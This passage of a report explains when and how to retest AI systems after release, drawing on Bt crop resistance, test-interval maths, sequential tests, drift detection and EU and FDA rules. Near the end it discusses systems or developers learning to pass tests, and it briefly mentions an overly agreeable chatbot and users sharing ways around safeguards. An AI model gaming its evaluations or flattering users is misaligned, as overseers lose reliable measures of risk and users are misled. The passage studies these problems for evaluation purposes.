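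Regulators can check some of these assumptions before approval. They can measure the dose and breed wild insects for two generations to expose hidden resistance genes. One such study of European corn borers in the United States put the share of gene copies that confer resistance below 0.124%, with 95% certainty. EPA took this as support for its assumption of less than 0.1%, although the study's upper limit was slightly higher. EPA still had to assume in its models how far insects fly before mating and how many farmers would plant a refuge. It acknowledges that nobody can validate such models until resistance appears in the field.

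### Refuges, monitoring and compliance

A company can first grow a new Bt crop under an experimental permit, which limits the time and area. For full commercial use, EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* lists current requirements by crop and region. Corn with one protein against moth larvae needs a refuge equal to 20% of the crop in the Corn Belt and 50% in cotton-growing regions, where one of the pests feeds on both crops. Corn with two or more proteins that kill the same pest needs a refuge of 5% and 20% respectively, because an insect must resist all of them to survive.

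Companies must also look for resistance every year. If they find it, they have to limit its spread, for example by using insecticides or restricting sales in the area. The EPA is phasing out corn that relies on a single protein against rootworm, a beetle pest.

Monitoring often detects resistance too late. If one insect in 1,000 is resistant, researchers have to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, but in 2001 they usually aimed to test 100 to 200 per location. EPA's advisers thought the standard test could not detect resistance until at least 1% of gene copies were resistant, when some crops might already be failing. With a 20% refuge and 10% survival, the resistant share of gene copies rises from 1% to 10% in about six generations, which is little more than a year for pink bollworm in Arizona.

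Many farmers don't follow the plan either. In industry surveys reported by DTN Progressive Farmer's *How to Save Bt* (2020), 11% to 46% of corn growers did not plant their required refuge between 2011 and 2016. One solution is to sell bags with some ordinary seed already mixed in, so that farmers can't leave the refuge out. In cotton-growing regions, EPA still requires farmers who use these bags to plant a separate refuge.

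### The record over 25 years

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik et al., 2023) covers 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops. Each case is the response of one pest in one country to one Bt protein. In 26 cases, the crop had become less effective against some populations of the pest because of resistance, which is called practical resistance. There were only three such cases in 2005. Another 17 cases were early warnings, in which insects had become genetically less susceptible but the crop still worked. The other 30 showed no decrease in susceptibility. A later talk, *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025), updates the count to 30 cases of practical resistance out of 80.

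Comparing places that met the refuge strategy's conditions with places that didn't is a better test of the strategy than these totals, because many farmers used it poorly or not at all. Early models predicted resistance in as little as three years, and Arizona's pink bollworm seemed likely to develop it. But American farmers planted refuges for the first ten years, and no resistance appeared. From 2006, growers and the government released 11.4 billion sterile moths to replace the refuges, and in 2018 the government declared the pest eradicated. In India, where refuges were scarce, the same pest became resistant to both proteins in Bt cotton in less than ten years. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common.

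Bollworms provide a test of the dose condition. In 2000, EPA's advisers concluded that no American Bt cotton produced a high dose against the cotton bollworm. The minimum American refuge was 4%, and resistance appeared in 2002. Australia used the same protein against related species, also without a high dose, but required a 70% refuge. Those insects were still susceptible in 2004. The advisers had correctly identified a weak point in advance, but the American refuge was too small to make up for it.

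An earlier review of 77 studies, *Insect resistance to Bt crops* (2013), similarly found that resistance developed more slowly where refuges were abundant, resistance genes were initially rare, and insects needed two resistant copies to survive. None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Countries with larger refuges also differ in climate, farming and pest species, and eradication in Arizona required sterile moths as well as Bt cotton. But differences between countries can't easily explain why resistance in China both rose and fell as refuges changed.

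### What AI deployments often lack

Advance assessment worked in these fields partly because scientists knew the main mechanism. Fish that boats catch can't breed, and insects inherit resistance in predictable ways. Scientists could vary the uncertain quantities, such as growth rates and gene frequencies, in a simulation. Some AI systems come close to meeting these conditions. A lender could simulate its rule for moving a credit cut-off with applicants who pay anything from £50 to £500 to raise their score by a point. The simulation would show whether the rule gets stuck at a poor cut-off. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot or agent have no comparable account of what millions of people will try to do with it, and replaying old conversations doesn't provide one.

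Managers also need to measure whatever the rule is supposed to control. The tuna commission has three sources of data, and monitoring of Bt crops was less effective because resistant insects were hard to find. AI companies have far more data, but often not about the harm they need to control, such as what a chatbot's advice led someone to do a month later. A rule that uses user ratings to update a model could keep making the model worse while the ratings improve.

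A slow response gives people time to collect data and act on it. Tuna stocks took years to recover, so changing the catch every three years was fast enough. Some responses to AI are slow too, such as users learning to ignore poor advertisements over several months. But people can share a way around a chatbot's safeguards within hours, and Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, so a review every three months would be too slow for either.

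Many AI companies have the power to adjust, often more than a fisheries commission has. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, while the tuna commission needs its members to agree. But a company that publishes its model's parameters can't recall the copies, and restoring an old model doesn't undo a loan refusal or an attack. Companies that run general-purpose systems on their own servers more often lack a known mechanism and a reliable measure of harm. Without these, a company can simulate a rule for revising its model, but it has little reason to believe that the simulation includes the response that will matter.

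## When to test again after release

The tuna commission resets its catch limit every three years and checks every year for exceptional circumstances. An AI company has similar options for retesting a released system. It can test at fixed intervals, after certain events, or when continuous monitoring suggests that something is wrong.

Testing after certain events works best for changes the company makes itself, because it knows when it has retrained a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends evaluating any update that could increase risk before launching it, and putting large updates through the whole pre-release process again. It suggests judging an update's size by comparing the extra training with the original training, or by the gain on important benchmarks. It also counts new tools as updates, which matters because giving a model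 a web browser involves no extra training and may not change its benchmark scores.

Monitoring is better for changes in user behavior that the company can quickly see in its own data. The assistant whose users began to ask harder questions keeps its errors below 3% only while fewer than 20% of questions are hard. A company that needs to meet that standard could set a re-evaluation trigger at 15%, which means deciding in advance to run a new test when the share of hard questions reaches that level. If the share climbs from 10% towards 40% as slowly as in the earlier example, it passes 15% in the second month and 20% in the fourth, so the company has about two months to act.

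Testing at fixed intervals is meant to catch problems that triggers and monitoring miss. A chatbot's logs may not show that a user put off seeing a doctor, and a company can't set a trigger for an event it hasn't thought of. A study every six months that includes interviews with users might find such problems.

Incidents can also be triggers. OpenAI, for example, paused an internal deployment in 2026 after incidents and later resumed it.

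### How long to wait between tests

A simple calculation illustrates how to choose an interval. Suppose a test costs *c* and finds every error, and the company corrects the errors immediately. Conditions then change, and the daily cost of undetected errors grows by *h* each day, so *t* days after the test it is *ht*. Over an interval of *T* days, these costs add up to *hT*²/2. Adding the cost of one test and dividing by *T* gives an average daily cost of

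*c*/*T* + *hT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *h*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*h*).

If a test costs $50,000 and *h* is $1,000 per day per day, the cheapest interval is √100, or 10 days:

| Interval | Daily cost of testing | Daily cost of undetected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
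| 10 days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 days | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 40 days | $1,250 | $20,000 | $21,250 |

Testing twice or half as often as is optimal costs only 25% more. An estimate of *h* would have to be wrong by a factor of four to cause a mistake that large, so a rough estimate is enough. Nobody knows *h* before release, but a company can start with short intervals and lengthen them if the first few tests find little change.

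The formula leaves out the time needed to test and repair the system. If that takes a week, each repair is seven days out of date when it takes effect, which adds $7,000 to the daily cost no matter how often the company tests. Cutting the delay to two days would save $5,000 a day, as much as the company spends on testing.

### Harm that a later test can't undo

The formula assumes that harm is a running cost that stops when the company finds the error. Suppose instead that the error could cause a single loss of $1 billion, and that the daily chance of this loss rises by one in 100,000 for each day since the last test. The expected daily cost then grows by $10,000 each day until the next test, and the formula gives an interval of about three days. The company would still run about a 0.6% chance of the disaster each year. More frequent tests would lower that chance, but they would cost more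 than they saved on average. A low average cost does little for people who could lose their lives or savings, and a company that goes bankrupt can't spread the loss over later years.

A test after release comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed. A staged release limits how many people a failure can reach, because the developer starts with a few users and adds more as evidence of safety accumulates. Shevlane and colleagues recommend combining this with continuous review, so that the developer can restrict or end the deployment at any time.

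In a staged release, the size of each increase in users matters because a failure too rare to appear among a few users can still harm many people in a larger group. Suppose 1,000 people use a system for a month and none of them suffers a serious failure. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3 per 1,000 users a month. At a rate just below that limit, expanding to 10,000 users would lead to about 30 failures in the next month. Expanding to 2,000 would lead to about six, and staying at 1,000 could still lead to three. Staged release therefore suits harms that society can tolerate in small numbers. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the developer has to prevent it in some other way, for example by withholding a dangerous tool.

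Early users may also be more expert or more patient than later users. Some effects, such as restaurants changing their booking rules, appear only when many people use a system. Each stage has to last long enough for people to adapt, or the developer will expand the release based on first reactions.

### False alarms from repeated checks

As with the tuna commission's yearly checks, each check of the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If a company checks a fresh sample of answers each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. If the company instead re-examines all the data collected so far, the risk grows more slowly because successive checks share data. It still reaches about 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 32% after 50.

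A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the planned number of checks, so each of ten checks has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but the company has to decide the number of checks in advance. A sequential test removes that restriction, so evaluators can look at the data after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

For the assistant, a sequential test could compare the 2% error rate measured before release with a rate of 5%. The evaluators start with a score of 1. Errors are 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so each error multiplies the score by 2.5. Correct answers are slightly less likely, so each one multiplies the score by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. The evaluators raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

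If the true error rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 1.

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the risk of a false alarm never exceeds 5%, however often the evaluators check the score. If the error rate has risen to 5%, the score takes about 200 answers on average to reach 20.

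This test can miss smaller increases in the error rate. At 3%, which already fails the company's standard, the score tends to shrink, so the test may never raise an alarm. The evaluators could compare 2% with 3% instead, but they would need about 1,400 answers to detect the rise.

A long good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 answers at an error rate of 2%, the score has typically fallen to about five millionths, and a jump to 5% would then take more than 900 answers to detect. Evaluators can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes an eventual false alarm certain, so they choose the threshold by how often they can tolerate one. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 answers apart, and a jump to 5% takes about 600 answers to detect.

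All these figures depend on someone checking whether each answer is right and on errors being independent. If one user asks the same difficult question 50 times, the score can rise quickly even though the system hasn't changed.

### What to record from the first day

A company can't repeat a system's first month in use, so it needs to decide early what to record. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, point out that by the time someone asks whether a system increased revenue, or whether a failure would have happened without it, the necessary evidence is often lost. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure its accuracy at 94%. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and logs every case in which doctors override it. The other let doctors use it as they liked and kept only the accuracy figure. The model may work equally well in both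 hospitals, but only the first can show whether it has improved care.

The records should include how much people use the system. If monthly incidents rise from 10 to 15 while use grows from 1 million to 3 million conversations, the incident rate has halved. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in US crash reports on automated vehicles, which don't include how far the vehicles drove. The reports can also be incomplete, and several may describe the same crash. A study of Waymo's driverless cars reports a crash rate over 7.14 million miles, but comparing it with human drivers' rate requires similar roads and conditions.

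The company also needs to record which version of the system produced each output, including that version's instructions, tools and permissions. A product name isn't enough, because the system can change while the name stays the same, as apparently happened with ChatGPT-5 before the "Spirals of Delusion" retest. If the system makes predictions, the company should also record what people did in response, as Vaid and colleagues recommend for hospitals.

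Finally, the company has to record failures and how it defined them. If it starts counting near misses in June, the June figures will look worse even if the system hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues add that companies often have the best data on their own systems but also an interest in the result. They recommend that companies explain how they collected and analysed the data, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

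### Telling feedback from outside drift

Even good records may not show why a system's inputs changed. A company could compare places with and without the system, but not if it released the system everywhere at once. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose deliberately varying the predictions to create a comparison.

Performative drift detection divides cases into groups by one feature. It ignores the model and gives every case in a group the same prediction, then swaps the groups' predictions after a set number of cases. A lender, for example, could approve everyone in one income band and refuse everyone in another, then reverse this a month later. If approvals encourage similar people to apply, applications should rise in whichever band the lender is approving. A recession could also change who applies, but those changes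 are unlikely to coincide with the lender's switches.

In each period, the software compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 to find which kinds became more common. A statistical test then checks whether those changes depended on the predictions.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tried the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. In one set of runs, it detected the strongest feedback 96% of the time and moderate feedback 72% of the time. It detected the weakest feedback in only 10% of runs, the same proportion as when there was no feedback. Across all the experiments, the false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20%, even though the statistical test used a 1% threshold. Evaluators therefore shouldn't take the results at face value, but should treat a detection as a reason to investigate further.

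The method mostly worked despite outside drift, but sudden changes that came more often than the swaps made feedback harder to detect. Of the two standard drift detectors tested, one looks for a rise in a model's errors. It missed the feedback every time because feedback can also reduce errors, as it did for the biased coin. The other looks for changes in the inputs. It detected feedback when the model in use was causing it, but couldn't distinguish that from outside drift.

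The new method's main drawback is that it requires deliberately wrong predictions. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that detection became less reliable when the method controlled fewer of the predictions. Reliability declined noticeably once a model that caused feedback of its own handled a quarter of the cases. A lender would therefore have to make arbitrary decisions about most applicants, and a hospital couldn't ethically tell doctors that sick patients were well. The method is easier to justify when the stakes are low, such as when choosing which video to show first.

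The method also works best soon after release, because once people have fully adapted to a model, the data stop changing and there is nothing left to detect. No real data with known feedback existed, so Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial feedback to three real datasets. It did well on loans and water quality but failed on credit-card transactions, of which only 0.172% were in the rarer class.

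### Reports from users

Users can report failures that don't appear in any log. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* considers how to combine such reports into an evaluation of a system. Users need a reason to send useful reports, and those who send them aren't a random sample.

Suppose younger and older users each experience 100 failures, but younger users report 20 and older users report 5. The company might conclude that the system fails younger people four times as often. Paying for reports would bring in more, but some would be false. The number of reports can also change without any change in the system, for example after a newspaper writes about its failures.

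Reports are therefore more useful for discovering a new kind of failure than for measuring how common it is. To measure that, the company can check a random sample of conversations or survey a random sample of users. Some failures need a separate test because users don't notice them, as happened with the students and the overly agreeable chatbot.

### Evidence with an expiry date

A company that tests again also has to decide when to stop relying on the old result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay argued that evaluations expire if the system learns during use. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) extends this to other AI systems by proposing that every piece of evidence should have a validity period. The period ends on a set date or when there is a change in something the result depends on, whichever comes first.

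For each result, the company records the exact configuration it tested, a date for review, and the components that the result depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how important the component is to the result:

| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Result no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
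| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Srivastava gives the invented example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A test of whether it could complete refunds above its limit depends critically on the model, so a major update invalidates the result. A drill that measures how quickly the company detects problems doesn't depend on the model, so its result still stands. The company therefore doesn't have to repeat every test after each update, but its permission to run the agent can't last longer than the evidence supporting it.

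Many small patches could add up to a large change without requiring a test, so Srivastava recommends a limit on their total. His list of components covers the model, its tools, its data and the company's own controls, but not how people use the system. This gap matters more for deployment feedback. If users start asking harder questions, the result might still count as valid until its review date. A company could fix this by adding a condition to the record, such as a limit on the share of hard questions. Nobody has tested the framework in practice, and Srivastava describes his table as an illustration for organisations to adapt.

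A company can check whether an assumption still holds only if someone has written it down. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, which developers revise throughout a system's life. In a Reward Report, developers state what the system is designed to optimise, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would show that they were wrong. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and others for systems that play games, recommend films and control traffic.

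Proponents of Reward Reports argue that publishing a new model card, a short description of a model and its test results, with every version would not be enough. A model card doesn't explain why the developers chose their methods or what would make them reconsider. In one of the proponents' examples, navigation apps caused congestion in Los Gatos, California, by sending drivers down a shortcut that couldn't handle the traffic. A Reward Report could have listed the assumption that the shortcut would remain fast, along with the journey times that would disprove it. Developers could then have tested the system again when journey times reached that level. The report is only useful, though, if developers keep it up to date and act on it.

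### The cost of testing, and learning to pass

Frequent testing can be expensive. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) make continuous monitoring the last of six stages in evaluating AI in real workplaces and schools. They acknowledge that many teams may be unable to sustain this work alone, and call for shared tools and methods.

Srivastava would base the amount of monitoring and retesting on how serious the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how good the safeguards and evidence are, and whether the company would detect a problem in time. In his highest tier, software checks for warning signs every day, people review them every week, and the company retests its safeguards every month. Its permission to run the system lasts at most 90 days. In the lowest tier, the software checks are monthly and the other checks are yearly. If the company can't afford all of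 this, it funds the higher tiers first, lists what it has left out, and keeps some money for random audits. Whether this prevents more harm than spreading the effort evenly is also untested.

Another objection to repeated testing is that developers, or the systems themselves, can learn to pass the tests. Shevlane and colleagues warn that if developers train a model on a test, its score no longer indicates risk. Developers can do this by accident when test questions appear online and end up in the training data. Even without such training, scores can become somewhat less informative, because developers keep the methods that produce passing models.

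Choosing the best score can mislead even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 200 questions. On average a version will fail 10 questions, but the best will typically fail only about five. The developer releases that version and reports a failure rate of 2.5%, although it would fail 5% of the time on new questions.

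Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private and limiting their overlap with the training tasks. In the example, the developer could use the 200 questions to choose a version, then measure its failure rate with a separate, secret set. Even a secret set becomes less useful over time, because developers learn from every result, so they can add recent conversations not used for training. If the system learns during use, the developer also has to keep the tests out of its memory and training data.

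This objection therefore applies mainly to reusing the same test and learning from its results. A company that samples new conversations every week can test often without making its test much easier to pass, as long as it doesn't train on those conversations.

### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers plan some changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer should describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, but must still test each one as the plan requires.

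Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that under the guidance, a change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the device's intended use.

A plan's value depends on the test it contains. Suppose that, under its plan, a manufacturer accepts a retrained risk model if its AUC on recent hospital records is high enough. As the radiotherapy example showed, doctors' responses to an earlier version can raise the AUC while patients do worse, so the manufacturer could accept a harmful update. A better plan would account for how doctors had used the predictions, or require a new trial after a large change.

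The EU's AI Act has several relevant provisions for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. Article 15 is the only one that mentions feedback loops by name. It covers systems that continue to learn after release and requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It doesn't cover a model that stays unchanged while loan applicants adapt to it.

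Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes planned in the original assessment don't count, similar to the FDA's rule. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, including hiring and credit, the developer carries out the assessment itself.

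Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring could reveal that users have changed their behaviour, but the article does not set an interval or a threshold for testing again.

The EU has postponed many of these duties. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. An online guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts. The new dates are therefore 2 December 2027 and 2 August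 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the monitoring requirement also has a grace period.

General-purpose models are covered by a separate, voluntary EU code of practice, published in 2025. For the most advanced models, a company that signs the code must update its risk report when it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or in how people use it, a serious incident, and new findings that undermine earlier tests. If the company itself is changing the model, it must complete the new assessment before making the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

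The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set numerical triggers for testing again. It required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting better performance from the model. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic rewrote the policy around published Risk Reports in February 2026, so these triggers are no longer its commitment.

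| Rule | What requires a new test or assessment | Whether a change in use alone is enough |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | A planned change has to pass the plan's tests; some other changes need a new application | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing specific; developers have to reduce feedback in systems that keep learning | No |
| AI Act, Article 43 | A substantial modification | No, unless the developer changes the intended purpose |
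| AI Act, Article 72 | Nothing specific; developers have to monitor performance | No, but monitoring may detect it |
| EU code of practice | A material change, a serious incident or new contrary evidence; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, if it undermines the case for the model's safety |
| Anthropic's October 2024 policy | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | No |

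Most of these triggers depend on changes to the system, which are easier for a regulator to define and for a company to notice than changes in how it is used. If the invented assistant were a high-risk system under the AI Act, its error rate could rise from 2% to 5% without requiring a new assessment under Article 43, because only the users' questions had changed. Its developer would have to rely on monitoring under Article 72 to discover the increase.
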